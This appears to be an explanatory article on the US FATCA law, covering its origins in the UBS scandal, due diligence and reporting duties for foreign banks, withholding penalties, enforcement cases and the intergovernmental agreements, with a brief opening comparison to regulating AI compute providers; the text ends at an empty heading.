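# FATCA and the use of US market access to impose reporting duties abroad, from banks to data centers

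## Why the United States needed foreign banks to report on its taxpayers

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), a United States law of 2010, requires foreign financial institutions, including banks, custodians, investment funds and some insurers, to look for Americans among their customers and report those customers' accounts. An institution that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a similar scheme, the Common Reporting Standard, which more than a hundred jurisdictions have since adopted.

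FATCA is an example of extraterritorial regulation, which changes conduct outside the territory of the state that makes the rules. The United States cannot send inspectors into a bank in Zurich, but it controls access to American securities and to most dollar payments, and FATCA puts a condition on that access. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips and cloud services might try the same approach to make foreign data centers identify the customers who rent their computing power to train and run AI models.

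### A tax that follows the citizen

Most countries tax the people who live in them. The United States also taxes its citizens who live abroad on their worldwide income, which almost no other country does, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The Dizzying Tax Challenges for U.S. Citizens or Residents Living Abroad* (2024). An American who has worked in Lisbon for twenty years and has no income from the United States must still file a US return. Anyone born on US soil is a citizen, as are many children born abroad to American parents, so the duty also applies to "accidental Americans" who may not know they are citizens.

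The United States has taxed its citizens abroad for as long as it has had an income tax, according to *A proposal to end citizenship-based taxation for US citizens living overseas*, in the accounting magazine The Tax Adviser. The article names Eritrea and Myanmar as the other countries that do so. It also cites a US government estimate of 4.4 million citizens abroad in 2022 and a private estimate of 5.5 million. An exclusion for some foreign earnings and a credit for foreign taxes reduce what many of them owe, but do not remove the duty to file. In December 2024 Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill to let citizens abroad opt out of most of these tax and filing duties. The bill had not been reintroduced by mid-2026, according to Greenback Expat Tax Services' *Residence-Based Taxation for Americans Abroad*.

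The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is therefore interested in the foreign accounts of two groups. Some account holders live in the United States and have moved money abroad to hide it, while others live abroad and need an account to receive their salary. The scandals that preceded FATCA involved the first group, but the law covers both.

### Why the tax authority could not see the money

When a bank in Ohio pays interest to a customer, it reports the customer's name and the amount to the IRS on a 1099 form. The customer knows this and usually reports the income. In *Tax Compliance* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, found that compliance was poor wherever no third party reports to the IRS. A foreign bank with no American business had no reason to send a 1099. GAO also said that once money has moved offshore, the US government generally has no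 authority to make foreign banks or foreign governments help collect the tax.

The tax lost to offshore evasion is hard to estimate because people took trouble to conceal it. *Tax Haven Banks and U.S. Tax Compliance* (2008), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put the yearly loss from offshore abuse at $100 billion, a figure that politicians repeated for years. The subcommittee built that figure from several studies, and a good part of it is profit-shifting by multinational companies, which reporting on personal bank accounts would not reduce. The study it cites on evasion by individuals puts the loss at $40 billion to $70 billion.

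Bank secrecy made the concealment dependable. In the countries that offered it, bankers faced civil or criminal penalties for revealing a customer's affairs, even to foreign tax authorities. Swiss law also treated ordinary tax evasion as an administrative offense, and only "tax fraud", which was narrow and difficult to prove, as a crime. Under its 1951 treaty with the United States, Switzerland would exchange information only in cases of such fraud. A revised treaty of 1996 widened the definition to cover forged documents and elaborate schemes of lies, but someone who just didn't report a Swiss account still had a fair chance of falling outside it.

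Where a country did cooperate, it usually exchanged information on request, meaning that one tax authority wrote to another with a specific question about a specific taxpayer. By 2008 the United States had more than 60 tax treaties and more than 20 narrower agreements on tax information, many of them with known tax havens. The OECD had also pressed havens to promise exchange on request. It named 35 offshore jurisdictions in 2000, and by 2008 only Liechtenstein, Monaco and Andorra were still refusing. But these promises were of limited use against secret accounts, which are designed to avoid raising suspicion, because a tax authority had to suspect a particular person, and usually had to know roughly where the account was, before it could ask anything.

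Tax authorities therefore tended to learn account holders' names from leaks. In early 2008, authorities around the world received data from a former employee of a Liechtenstein trust company, with details of about 1,400 people who had accounts at LGT, a bank owned by Liechtenstein's princely family. No treaty had produced a comparable disclosure, and nearly a dozen countries announced investigations within months.

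Some countries already exchanged account data regularly and in bulk. European Union countries had been sending each other data on savings interest since 2006, but their scheme did not cover dividends or accounts in the name of a company or trust. The United States routinely exchanged account data only with Canada.

### The Qualified Intermediary program

The United States first tried to enlist foreign banks directly in 2001, when new regulations told US institutions to withhold 30% of the income on American investments in a foreign bank's account unless the bank revealed who owned the investments. Foreign banks hated this because it broke their secrecy and gave American competitors a list of their best customers.

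Under the Qualified Intermediary (QI) program, a foreign bank signed a 65-page agreement with the IRS and agreed to identify its customers. Customers who traded US securities through the bank's QI accounts had to declare on a form whether they were American. The bank sent the IRS a Form 1099 naming each American customer, but reported only totals for everyone else. If a thousand Germans and Italians at a Swiss bank received dividends from American shares, the IRS received the total dividends and the tax due on them, but no names.

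About 7,000 institutions signed up over the program's first seven years. GAO considered the program an improvement because a foreign bank that deals with its customers face to face can check their documents better than a broker in New York. But only about 12.5% of the $293 billion in US income that went abroad in 2003 passed through these banks. The banks' outside auditors had no duty to follow up signs of fraud, and the IRS resisted imposing one because the banks were spread over some 70 countries that define fraud differently.

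The larger problem was what the agreement did not cover. It applied to American securities, so an American who sold them and bought European bonds was no longer reported, even if the bank knew who the customer was. It also relied on legal ownership. US tax law treats a corporation as the owner of its own assets, so when a Liechtenstein foundation or a Panamanian company opened the account, the bank could record a foreign customer. The bank had no obligation to report the US taxpayer behind the company, even if its own identification file named that person.

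James Marsh, a Florida builder, used both gaps. LGT helped him set up Liechtenstein foundations that held more than $49 million by 2007. After joining the QI program, the bank advised him to remove US securities from the foundations, and it classified the accounts as foreign-owned.

Nobody knew how common this was. GAO found that foreign corporations received 68.4% of the US income that went abroad in 2003, and warned that Americans could be "masquerading as foreign corporations" to escape tax, but it could not say how many were. Many of those corporations must have been ordinary foreign businesses. Still, the warning led the Senate Finance Committee's leaders, Max Baucus and Chuck Grassley, to demand tougher enforcement in January 2008 (Senate Finance Committee, *Baucus, Grassley call on IRS to act quickly on recommendations*, 2008). The missing evidence later came from UBS.

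### The UBS case

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American, worked as a private banker in Geneva for UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, from 2001 to 2005. In 2007 he gave the Senate subcommittee documents and testimony about how the bank served its American customers. In June 2008 he pleaded guilty to conspiring with a property developer, Igor Olenicoff, to hide $200 million and evade $7.2 million in tax.

The subcommittee's report appeared the next month. UBS told the investigators that it had about 20,000 Swiss accounts for American clients and had never disclosed some 19,000 of them to the IRS. All the accounts together held about $17.9 billion. In the first ten months of 2005, the bank earned about 180 million Swiss francs from the undisclosed accounts and 22 million from the disclosed ones.

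In 2001, the year UBS joined the QI program, its American clients sold more than $2 billion of US securities to keep their names out of the reports. At least 250 of them moved money into new accounts under the names of companies, trusts or foundations, which UBS treated as foreign although it knew who the real owners were. In November 2002 the bank wrote to reassure its American clients that none of this put their identities at risk. The subcommittee's staff concluded that such practices did not technically violate the QI agreement, but prosecutors treated the sham entities as fraud.

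Two legal actions against the bank followed, and both came into conflict with Swiss law. The criminal case moved faster. In February 2009 UBS accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the accused meets certain terms. It admitted helping Americans hide accounts and agreed to pay $780 million, according to the Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. It also handed over client data immediately, on an order from the Swiss financial regulator. That first batch covered a little over 250 clients, as InvestmentNews reported in *Justice Dept. drops 'most significant tax case' in U.S. history* (2010).

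The civil case targeted everyone else. In July 2008 a Florida court had let the IRS serve a "John Doe" summons, an order for information about people the IRS cannot name. The summons addressed the weakness of exchange on request, and it eventually sought the identities of 52,000 account holders. Switzerland told the court that Swiss law forbade UBS to comply. The Swiss Federal Office of Justice, in *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*, calls what followed a "conflict over sovereignty". That description is fair because UBS could obey one country's courts only by breaking the other country's law.

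The two governments settled in August 2009. The United States stopped trying to enforce the summons, and Switzerland agreed to process a treaty request covering about 4,450 accounts within a year. The agreement nearly failed in January 2010, when a Swiss court blocked the release of one client's data in a test case about continued and severe tax evasion, and the Swiss government had to take the agreement to parliament to save it. By November 2010 Switzerland had delivered about 4,000 cases, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *Switzerland and the United States* (2010), and the IRS permanently withdrew the summons.

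The Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* promised "substantially all of the accounts of interest". Yet the 4,450 accounts covered amounted to about one for every twelve people in the original demand, and less than a quarter of the accounts that UBS had called undeclared. The summons may have been too broad, or Washington may have accepted what it could get. The names also led to fewer prosecutions than might be expected. According to a 2014 Senate report excerpted by beSpacific, the Justice Department had failed to hold most of some 4,700 named UBS account holders accountable.

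Fear of exposure led more taxpayers to come forward than bank data identified. More than 14,700 disclosed hidden foreign accounts, at UBS and elsewhere, under an IRS voluntary disclosure program in 2009, as RTTNews reported in *Justice Department, IRS Announce Results of UBS Settlement*. They paid back taxes and interest, plus penalties of 20% of the unpaid tax and 20% of the account's highest value. Taxpayers who waited until the bank had handed over their names lost the right to those terms and risked a penalty of up to half the account's value for each year they willfully failed to report it.

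### From one bank to all of them

This method did not scale, because it had taken an insider, a criminal charge, a court fight and a treaty negotiation to get information on a few thousand accounts at a single bank. The subcommittee wanted reporting to be routine. In 2008 it recommended that participating foreign banks report every American client, whether or not the client held US securities, and identify the people behind companies and trusts. For banks that refused, it proposed expulsion from the QI program and a power for the Treasury to bar them from dealing with US financial institutions.

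That threat was serious because a bank can't leave the American market as easily as its customers can. A UBS client could sell his American shares in an afternoon, but the bank had thousands of other clients, most of them not American, who wanted to own such shares. Because US securities trade in dollars, UBS needed accounts at US institutions to buy them. Ordinary dollar payments between foreign banks usually pass through American banks too. UBS also had a large business inside the United States, where it had bought the brokerage Paine Webber in 2000. By 2008 virtually every major Swiss bank had signed a QI agreement, and so had 13 of the 15 banks in Liechtenstein, where banks mainly sold secrecy. An internal LGT presentation from 2001 gave the reason: "No Banking Secrecy without QI Status". A small bank with only local customers might manage without access to the American market, but few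 banks that served wealthy foreigners could.

Congress passed FATCA in March 2010, while Swiss officials were still working through the UBS files. The UBS affair was one cause of the law, but GAO had found gaps in the QI program before the scandal broke. FATCA closely follows the subcommittee's approach. It bases reporting on the customer's nationality and tax residence instead of the securities in the account, and it penalizes banks that don't report. It also gets around the lack of authority that GAO had described by imposing the penalty on payments leaving the United States, where American law plainly applies. But FATCA could not change Swiss law, under which a bank that sent its customers' names to Washington might still be committing an offense.

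## How FATCA works inside a foreign bank

FATCA relies on a 30% withholding tax that serves mainly as a threat to foreign financial institutions that don't cooperate. Under section 1471 of the *Internal Revenue Code* (Title 26 of the U.S. Code), a foreign institution loses 30% of its American interest, dividends and similar income unless it has an agreement with the IRS. An institution that signs must report on its American customers every year, answer the IRS's follow-up questions, and withhold 30% from certain payments to customers and other banks that refuse to cooperate.

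Congress anticipated the conflict with bank secrecy. Where local law forbids a report, the bank must ask the customer to waive the law's protection, and must close the account if the customer doesn't agree within a reasonable time. But some countries' laws didn't let customers waive secrecy or didn't let banks close accounts, so a bank there could not lawfully keep its agreement under FATCA. The United States avoided most of these conflicts through agreements with foreign governments, under which most banks now report to their own country's tax authority. The work inside the bank is much the same either way, because those agreements borrow heavily from the US Treasury's regulations.

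### Which institutions and accounts count

The statute covers any foreign entity that takes deposits, holds financial assets for other people as a substantial part of its business, or mainly invests or trades in securities. This includes investment funds in the Cayman Islands as well as banks in Zurich. Because a fund has investors instead of depositors, FATCA treats each investor's stake as an account, unless the stakes trade regularly on an established market. The statute also covers insurers that issue policies with a cash value, which customers can use much like savings accounts.

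Payments that belong to foreign governments, central banks and international organizations are exempt. Treasury can also treat low-risk institutions as compliant without a full agreement, and has created such a category for banks whose business is essentially local.

An account is a "US account" if its holder is a specified US person, or a foreign company or similar entity with a substantial American owner, usually one with a stake of more than 10%. Specified US persons exclude listed companies, tax-exempt organizations and some others that pose little risk of evasion. Including accounts that Americans own through foreign entities closes the gap that had protected James Marsh's foundations.

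The detailed definitions are in *Definitions applicable to section 1471* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. Under the August 2026 version, if an American woman and her French husband share a $100,000 account, the whole account is a US account. If both spouses are American, the bank attributes the full $100,000 to each of them. An account in a foreigner's name is also a US account if he only manages it for an American under a power of attorney.

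A deposit account falls outside the definition if only individuals hold it and each holder has no more than $50,000 on deposit at the bank at year-end. The bank adds up only deposits for this test, so a customer with $35,000 in savings and $45,000 in securities keeps the exemption for the savings account. The bank can ignore the exemption and report everything, which may be simpler. Many pension accounts are exempt too, if the local tax authority already receives reports on them, early withdrawals carry a penalty, and contributions stay under $50,000 a year or $1 million over a lifetime.

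### Registration

A bank joins FATCA by registering with the IRS. In a country without an intergovernmental agreement, it accepts the full terms of a foreign financial institution (FFI) agreement. Elsewhere, it registers on the terms its government has negotiated. A fund manager can also register as a "sponsor" and do the FATCA work for many small funds, according to the IRS registration guide *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* (2015).

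The IRS then issues a Global Intermediary Identification Number, or GIIN, and adds the bank to a public list. Before paying the bank a dividend, a broker in New York asks for the number and looks it up, a check that a computer can do. The broker doesn't have to know whether the bank searched its records carefully, because that is a matter for whichever tax authority supervises the bank.

Under *FFI agreement* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank can generally take part in FATCA only if every other financial institution in its corporate group also takes part or qualifies for an exemption. A group consists of companies under more than 50% common ownership. Without this rule, a bank could move its American clients to a sister company and still collect American dividends in full.

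### Searching the accounts a bank already has

A large bank may have millions of customers and may never have asked most of them about their citizenship. Treasury didn't require it to write to them all. The bank looks instead for signs of a connection to the United States in the records it already has, and asks questions only if it finds one. The regulation lists seven such signs:

- a note in the records that the customer is a US citizen or resident
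- a US place of birth
- a current US home or mailing address, including a post office box
- a current US telephone number
- standing instructions to send money to an account in the United States
- a power of attorney or signing authority for someone with a US address
- an "in care of" or "hold mail" address, if the bank has no other address for the customer

How hard the bank must look depends on what the account was worth when its agreement took effect.

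| Account | Value | What the bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual's existing account | $50,000 or less | No search |
| Individual's existing cash value insurance policy or annuity | $250,000 or less | No search |
| Individual's existing account or policy | Above those limits, up to $1 million | Search the electronic records |
| Individual's existing account or policy | Over $1 million | Search the electronic records, review paper records where the electronic ones are incomplete, and ask the customer's relationship manager |
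| Existing account of a company or other entity | $250,000 or less | No review |
| Existing account of a company or other entity | Over $250,000 | Establish what kind of entity it is and, where relevant, who owns it |

The US agreement with India, reproduced by Tax Management India, sets the same thresholds for individual accounts and uses account values on June 30, 2014. A bank must later review an account that was under the limit if its balance exceeds $1 million at the end of a later year, or if new information suggests that the customer is American. For instance, when a customer gives a US telephone number while opening a second account, the bank must review the first one if its computers link the two.

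Those links also matter for the thresholds, because a bank adds accounts together only if its system connects them. In one example in the regulation, an American owns $45,000 of common stock and $35,000 of preferred stock in a foreign fund. The fund's computer links the two holdings through her foreign tax number, so together they exceed $50,000 and the fund must search them. She also has $15,000 of the fund's debt, which the system doesn't link to her shares, and the fund can ignore it. An institution with old and fragmented software may therefore have less to search than one with a good customer database.

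Treasury accepted that the electronic search would miss people. A bank doesn't have to open the paper file of a customer whose accounts hold less than $1 million, even if the file contains a copy of a passport showing an American birthplace. Under the regulation, the bank then has no "reason to know" that the customer is American. Treasury made this concession to limit costs, and it helped both accidental Americans with modest savings and evaders who kept their accounts small.

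For accounts above $1 million, the bank must search much more thoroughly. If its electronic records lack the relevant fields, it must look through the customer's main file and, where necessary, the latest account-opening contract, identity documents, powers of attorney and payment instructions from the previous five years. It must also find out whether the customer's relationship manager at the bank knows that the customer is American.

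### What happens when the bank finds a sign

A sign of US status gives the bank reason to ask the customer, who can rebut it. The evidence required depends on the sign. A customer with US and foreign telephone numbers needs either a tax form declaring foreign status or a suitable identity document, while a customer with a US address needs both.

A US birthplace is harder to explain away, since it normally makes a person a citizen. The customer must show a passport or similar proof of another nationality and a Certificate of Loss of Nationality, which the State Department issues to people who have given up US citizenship. Instead of the certificate, the customer can sign a declaration of foreign status and give a reasonable written explanation of how they lost citizenship or why they never acquired it at birth. Accidental Americans usually can't give such an explanation, though the child of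 a foreign diplomat can.

A customer who can't prove non-US status has to complete Form W-9, which Americans use to give their taxpayer number, and waive any local secrecy rule that would stop the bank from reporting. Many accidental Americans don't have a taxpayer number, and the IRS has granted banks some relief when it is missing.

A customer who fails to answer reasonable requests becomes a "recalcitrant account holder", even if the customer isn't American. For example, a Belgian who once worked in Chicago can become recalcitrant by ignoring the bank's letters. Under the full FFI agreement, the bank reports such accounts separately and deducts 30% from American income that it pays into them. If the account is dormant, the bank can keep the deducted money in escrow until the customer reappears.

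### New customers

For accounts opened since July 2014, the bank checks the customer's status at opening. Bloomberg Law's *New Individual Accounts Under FATCA IGAs* says the bank must determine whether the customer is a US person for income tax purposes, and that the procedure varies with the bank's location. Under most intergovernmental agreements, the customer signs a self-certification stating where he or she is resident for tax. Under Treasury's own regulation, the bank can use either suitable identity documents or a US tax form declaring foreign status. The exemption for deposits of up to $50,000 also applies to new accounts.

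The bank must compare the customer's answer with everything else it collects when it opens the account, including the identity checks it makes under money-laundering rules. If a customer declares that he is not a US person but his passport gives Houston as his birthplace, the bank has reason to doubt the declaration and must resolve the contradiction. This check is stricter than the electronic search of old accounts, but it costs less per customer because the person is already at the desk or filling in the online form and wants the bank to open the account.

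For a new company account, the bank must establish the company's status within 90 days or before it makes a payment that FATCA covers, whichever comes first. A bakery or an engineering firm generally needs only to show that it runs a real business. A company that mostly collects investment income must identify its substantial American owners or declare that it has none.

### The annual report

Each year the bank files a Form 8966, the FATCA Report, for every US account. Under Treasury's regulation the deadline is March 31 of the following year, and banks that ask get an automatic 90-day extension. The report contains the customer's name, address and taxpayer number, the account number, the balance and the payments made to the account during the year. For a company with American owners, it gives the company's name and the details of each substantial owner.

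For a deposit account, "payments" means interest. For an account that holds securities, it means dividends, interest, other income and the total received from sales. The bank normally reports the balance at the end of the year, or the yearly average if that is what it tells the customer.

The statute called for a more intrusive report covering gross receipts and withdrawals, but Treasury had the power to narrow it. Under the narrower version, the IRS doesn't see each deposit. If an American puts $300,000 of undeclared consulting fees into a foreign account, the IRS sees a larger balance and some interest, and has to ask where the money came from. That is still far more than it could usually learn before 2010.

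Treasury requires each participating bank to appoint a "responsible officer", who certifies the bank's compliance to the IRS every three years. After the first review of old accounts, the officer also had to certify that, to the best of his or her knowledge, the bank had not helped customers avoid FATCA since August 6, 2011. The regulation's examples include suggesting that clients split or empty their accounts or remove American details from their records.

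If the officer's certificate or the yearly reports raise doubts, the IRS can ask for the bank's internal procedures and request a review by an outside auditor. If the IRS finds a serious failure, it sends a notice of default and normally gives the bank 45 days to fix it. If the bank doesn't answer, the IRS can terminate its status. The bank then has 30 days to tell every payer that relied on that status, and it needs written permission to register again.

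### What refusal costs

The 30% tax applies to "withholdable payments", which include interest, dividends and other regular income from American sources. Ordinary US tax rules already impose a 30% tax on much of the income foreigners receive from the United States, but with large exceptions. Foreign investors pay no US tax on interest from most American bonds, and treaties often cut the rate on dividends to 15%. A bank outside FATCA loses these exceptions when it receives the payment.

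If a bank refuses to take part in FATCA, the resulting US tax can be larger than the bank's whole profit, because it is a share of gross income. For example, a bank in a country with no US tax treaty might raise $200 million from depositors, to whom it pays 4%, and buy American corporate bonds paying 5%. The bonds bring in $10 million a year, normally free of US tax, and the depositors receive $8 million, which leaves the bank $2 million. If the bank refuses to take part, the payers deduct $3 million from the interest, and the bank loses $1 million a year.

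If taking part cost the bank $2 million in the first year, for software and searches, and $500,000 in each later year, it would spend $4 million over five years to avoid $15 million in tax. These costs are invented, and a bank with branches in thirty countries would pay much more. But if taking part costs $500,000 a year, a bank with less than about $1.7 million of annual American income would save money by paying the tax instead.

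If the bonds belonged to the bank's clients, the tax would come out of the clients' income. A German saver with nothing to hide could try to reclaim the money from the IRS, but would find it easier to move to another bank. For a bank that manages other people's wealth, losing such clients could cost more than the tax.

A non-participating bank that owns the income itself normally can't recover the withheld tax. The preamble to the 2013 regulations, reproduced in Tax Notes' *IRS Publishes Long-Awaited Final Regs on FATCA Implementation*, rules out a refund or credit unless a treaty requires one. A bank in a country whose treaty exempts interest may be able to recover its $3 million, but only after filing a claim and waiting. The penalty is heaviest for banks in countries without a treaty, which include many of the traditional tax havens.

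Foreign companies that are not financial institutions face a similar choice. Under section 1472, a payer must deduct 30% from such a company's American income unless the company names its substantial American owners or certifies that it has none. Listed companies and some others are exempt. So an American can't avoid FATCA by setting up a shell company to receive dividends without a foreign bank in between, unless the company lies about its owner.

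### The tax on sales that never began

In the example, the bank could also sell its American bonds and buy European ones. Under the original law, if the bank stayed outside FATCA, a payer would have had to deduct 30% of the whole sale price, because Congress had included "gross proceeds" from the sale of anything that can produce American interest or dividends. If the bank sold its bonds for the $200 million it had paid, it would have lost $60 million.

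Treasury postponed withholding on sale proceeds several times. Brokers objected that the firms that execute trades often don't collect tax documents from the parties, and that building a system to collect them would add little to compliance. Treasury and the IRS agreed in December 2018, and *Regulations Reducing Burden Under FATCA and Chapter 3* (2018) proposed to remove sale proceeds from the definition of payments subject to withholding, on the grounds that the tax on interest and dividends was already a significant incentive to take part. By then 113 jurisdictions had an intergovernmental agreement or were treated as having one.

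The proposal is in effect in practice, though it isn't final. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1042, Annual Withholding Tax Return for U.S. Source Income* let payers rely on it until final regulations appear, and Treasury does not seem to have issued any on this point by late 2026. The current U.S. Code still includes sale proceeds, so a later administration could try to bring the tax back without asking Congress.

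For now, the penalty is much weaker than the one Congress wrote. The bank in the example risks $3 million a year and can leave the American market without paying anything. A non-participating bank loses nothing if it trades only shares that pay no dividends, however large its profits.

### From bank to bank

A tax on American income gives banks without such income no direct reason to cooperate. Congress tried to reach them through banks that did have American income. An institution with an FFI agreement was to deduct 30% from "passthru payments" to recalcitrant customers and non-participating banks. The term covers American income that the institution passes on and any other payment "to the extent attributable" to American income.

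Suppose Bank A has an agreement and Bank B does not. Bank B owns no American securities, but it has $20 million on deposit with Bank A and earns $1 million a year in interest. Although Bank A is not American, part of that interest might count as a passthru payment because Bank A's own American investments help fund it.

In 2011 Treasury proposed a formula based on the share of American assets on the paying bank's books. If American assets made up a fifth of Bank A's total, Bank A would deduct 30% from a fifth of the interest, or $60,000 from $200,000. Bank B would then have a reason to join even though it had never bought an American bond. Once it joined, it would have to apply the same deduction to the banks that kept money with it. In principle the duty could have spread this way through the whole banking system, with no American payer involved after the first step.

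Institutions complained that the calculation was burdensome and complicated, and Treasury left the formula out of its 2013 regulations. It then repeatedly postponed the deduction for payments from foreign sources. Under the 2018 proposal, the deduction cannot start until two years after Treasury publishes a final definition of a "foreign passthru payment". Treasury does not appear to have published one, so banks do not make this deduction in 2026.

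A simpler part of the rule did take effect in July 2014. If Bank B doesn't comply with FATCA and owns American shares through an account at Bank A, Bank A must deduct 30% of the dividends before passing them on, or arrange for whoever pays Bank A to do so. Bank B therefore can't avoid the tax just by holding the shares through a compliant bank.

Bank B might still invest through a compliant fund. The fund has a valid number, so it receives American dividends in full, then pays the money to Bank B as its own dividend. Because the fund is foreign, its dividend is foreign too, and FATCA doesn't apply. Treasury described this "blocker" arrangement in the 2018 proposal but asked for suggestions instead of preventing it. It said it remained concerned about leaving foreign passthru payments untaxed for long.

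Treasury had some evidence of the gap's size because it had required banks with FFI agreements to report their foreign payments to non-participating institutions for 2015 and 2016. One commenter suggested using those reports to design a narrower rule. Treasury explained the delay by citing the number of intergovernmental agreements and the time banks would need, without citing what the reports contained. The spread of those agreements made passthru payments less important, because when a government requires all its banks to report, few of them remain subject to the deduction.

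### A tax is not a ban on dollars

FATCA lets an American institution keep an account for a non-participating bank and go on doing business with it, as long as the institution deducts the tax where it applies. People sometimes describe FATCA as a threat to cut banks off from the dollar, but the United States does that through blocking sanctions. When it imposes them on a foreign bank, American institutions must freeze the bank's property and stop dealing with it, and the bank can hardly make dollar payments at all.

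Many dollar payments aren't American income. If one of the bank's customers pays $5 million for Brazilian soybeans, the money may cross an account in New York, but FATCA withholding doesn't apply because the payment is for foreign goods. The same is true when the bank returns a deposit or exchanges dollars for euros. In the worked example, the bank that refuses to cooperate can still make all of these payments, but it loses $3 million because it owns American bonds.

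The Senate subcommittee's 2008 proposal to let Treasury shut out uncooperative banks was closer to a ban than the tax Congress chose. The tax is easier to apply because payers deduct it automatically and no official has to decide to punish a particular bank in an allied country. It is also easier for banks to bear, because a bank can compare losing 30% of its American income with the cost of reporting, or sell the assets that produce the income.

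The difference may be smaller in practice. A payer that fails to deduct the tax can owe the money itself, so a cautious American bank might prefer not to deal with a foreign bank that has no number. The foreign bank would then lose the account through a commercial decision rather than an order from the US government.

### How much enforcement there has been

The IRS has clear grounds for removing banks from its list. JD Supra's *What Happens If an FFI Loses Its GIIN* names several, including when a bank fails to submit a certification on time or admits that it can't make one. A bank that doesn't correct the fault loses its registration and its number. There is little public evidence of how often the IRS has removed a bank this way.

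Payers withheld $19.5 billion in tax in 2017 under the ordinary rules for foreign investors, which are separate from FATCA, according to IRS statistics. The amount withheld under FATCA is harder to establish. Even a very low total would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the threat of withholding had worked on nearly every bank, or that the banks outside the system had little American income to lose.

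There is better evidence that supervision was weak. In 2022 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, found that the IRS had departed significantly from its original plan for enforcing FATCA because it lacked resources. One remaining campaign looked for institutions that held accounts for Americans but had not filed a Form 8966. Under FATCA's design, a New York broker checks only whether a bank has a valid number, so a bank can register, receive its dividends in full and report nothing until the IRS notices.

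The first criminal conviction under FATCA came from an undercover operation against Loyal Bank, an offshore bank with offices in Budapest and in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In June 2017 an agent told Adrian Baron, a senior executive at the bank, that he was an American involved in stock manipulation. The agent asked for several company accounts without his name on any of the documents. Baron replied that the bank could open them and supply debit cards, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Former Executive of Loyal Bank Ltd Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Defraud* (2018).

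At a second meeting, in July, the agent explained that he needed to get around FATCA. Baron said the bank would not file a FATCA declaration unless the paperwork showed "obvious" American involvement. Over the next weeks, the bank opened the accounts without asking the agent for the information FATCA requires. Hungary extradited Baron a year later, and in September 2018 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States.

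He faced up to five years in prison, but the court sentenced him to time served, fined him $25,000 and ordered his removal to the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Willkie's *Federal prosecutors dismiss criminal indictments against Loyal Bank* (2026). Prosecutors charged the bank in March 2018 over a $50 million securities fraud and money-laundering scheme, which included an attempt to launder profits through the sale of a Picasso. Its regulator in Saint Vincent then ordered an examination, declared the bank insolvent and appointed liquidators. The liquidators signed a deferred prosecution agreement with a $2 million penalty in December 2024, and a judge dismissed the charges against the bank on June 18, 2026. The case against Linda Bullock, another former chief executive, was still open that month.

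The 30% tax played no visible part in the Loyal Bank case. Investigators used a fake customer, help from British and Hungarian authorities and an extradition request to catch the bank, much as an insider and a criminal charge had exposed UBS. Due diligence rules work on banks that want to comply or at least fear an audit. A banker willing to leave the American owner's name off the paperwork can still produce a file with no sign of a US connection.

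## How governments took over enforcement and the Common Reporting Standard followed

Foreign laws other than bank secrecy also stood in FATCA's way. When Congress passed FATCA in 2010, some governments protested that their privacy laws would not let banks report directly to American officials, according to *US opens FATCA implementation to the world* in International Tax Review. European data protection law let banks hand over personal data only on certain grounds, which did not include a duty under American law. Customers could consent, but their consent was open to legal challenge if they would otherwise lose their accounts. In Switzerland, anyone who did official work for a foreign state without permission could go to prison.

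Only the German government could change German law, so a heavier penalty on a bank in Frankfurt would not have solved this. The US Treasury therefore began to negotiate with governments.

### The bargain of 2012

In February 2012 the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom issued the *Joint Statement regarding an Intergovernmental Approach to Improving International Tax Compliance*. Under the plan, each European government would require its banks to find their American customers and report them to its own tax authority, which would send the data to the IRS automatically.

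In return, the United States would stop asking each bank to sign a full agreement with the IRS. It would treat the country's banks as compliant, so payers would not deduct the 30% tax. The banks would not have to close the accounts of customers who refused to answer questions, or deduct tax from payments to them. The United States also offered to collect data on accounts that residents of the five countries held in America and send it to their governments.

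Washington could give up so much of the original scheme because the aim, in the words of the statement, was "to achieve reporting, not to collect withholding tax". A French bank that ignored the rules would now break French law and answer to French officials. Under the agreements that followed, the IRS normally has to tell a bank's own government first if it finds a serious failure there. It can treat the bank as non-participating only if the problem continues, for 18 months under the most common type of agreement. Banks whose governments didn't act could still face the tax.

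### Model 1 and Model 2

In July 2012, the six governments said in a *Joint Communique* published by the US Treasury that they had together developed a standard text, which became Model 1. Under Model 1, a bank in Madrid sends its report to the Spanish tax authority, which passes it to the IRS within nine months of the year's end. Because Spanish law requires the report, the bank doesn't need the customer's consent.

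Model 1 has a reciprocal version, in which the IRS sends some data back, and a nonreciprocal version, in which it sends none. Treasury offers the reciprocal version only to countries that already have a tax treaty or a tax information agreement with the United States. The nonreciprocal version suits places such as the Cayman Islands, which have no income tax and little use for data on their residents' American accounts.

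In June 2012, Japan and Switzerland announced a second model (Model 2) with the US Treasury, under which banks report directly to the IRS instead of through their own government, according to Clearstream's *FATCA joint implementation statements by U.S. Treasury, Japan and Switzerland* (2012), a notice from a large securities depository. Under Model 2, the government instructs its banks to register and report, and removes the legal obstacles.

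Model 2 depends more on the customer's consent. A new American customer has to agree to reporting before the bank opens the account. If existing customers refuse, the bank reports only the number and total value of their accounts to the IRS. The IRS can then send the other government a "group request" for details of these customers without having to name them.

In 2026 the US Treasury's *Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act* page still lists 113 jurisdictions, 14 of them with Model 2 agreements. For about a hundred of them, Treasury dates the agreement's protection from June 30, 2014, the day before withholding began. Many governments had not signed by then, but Treasury accepted an "agreement in substance", meaning that the two sides had settled the terms. In *FATCA information for governments*, the IRS told banks in those jurisdictions to register as if the agreement existed.

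So many governments settled on terms by the same day that the threat of withholding seems to have influenced them. The pressure eased once a jurisdiction was on the list. Thailand's agreement, for example, came into force only in April 2024, nearly ten years after Thai banks began to benefit from it.

### Switzerland, China and Russia

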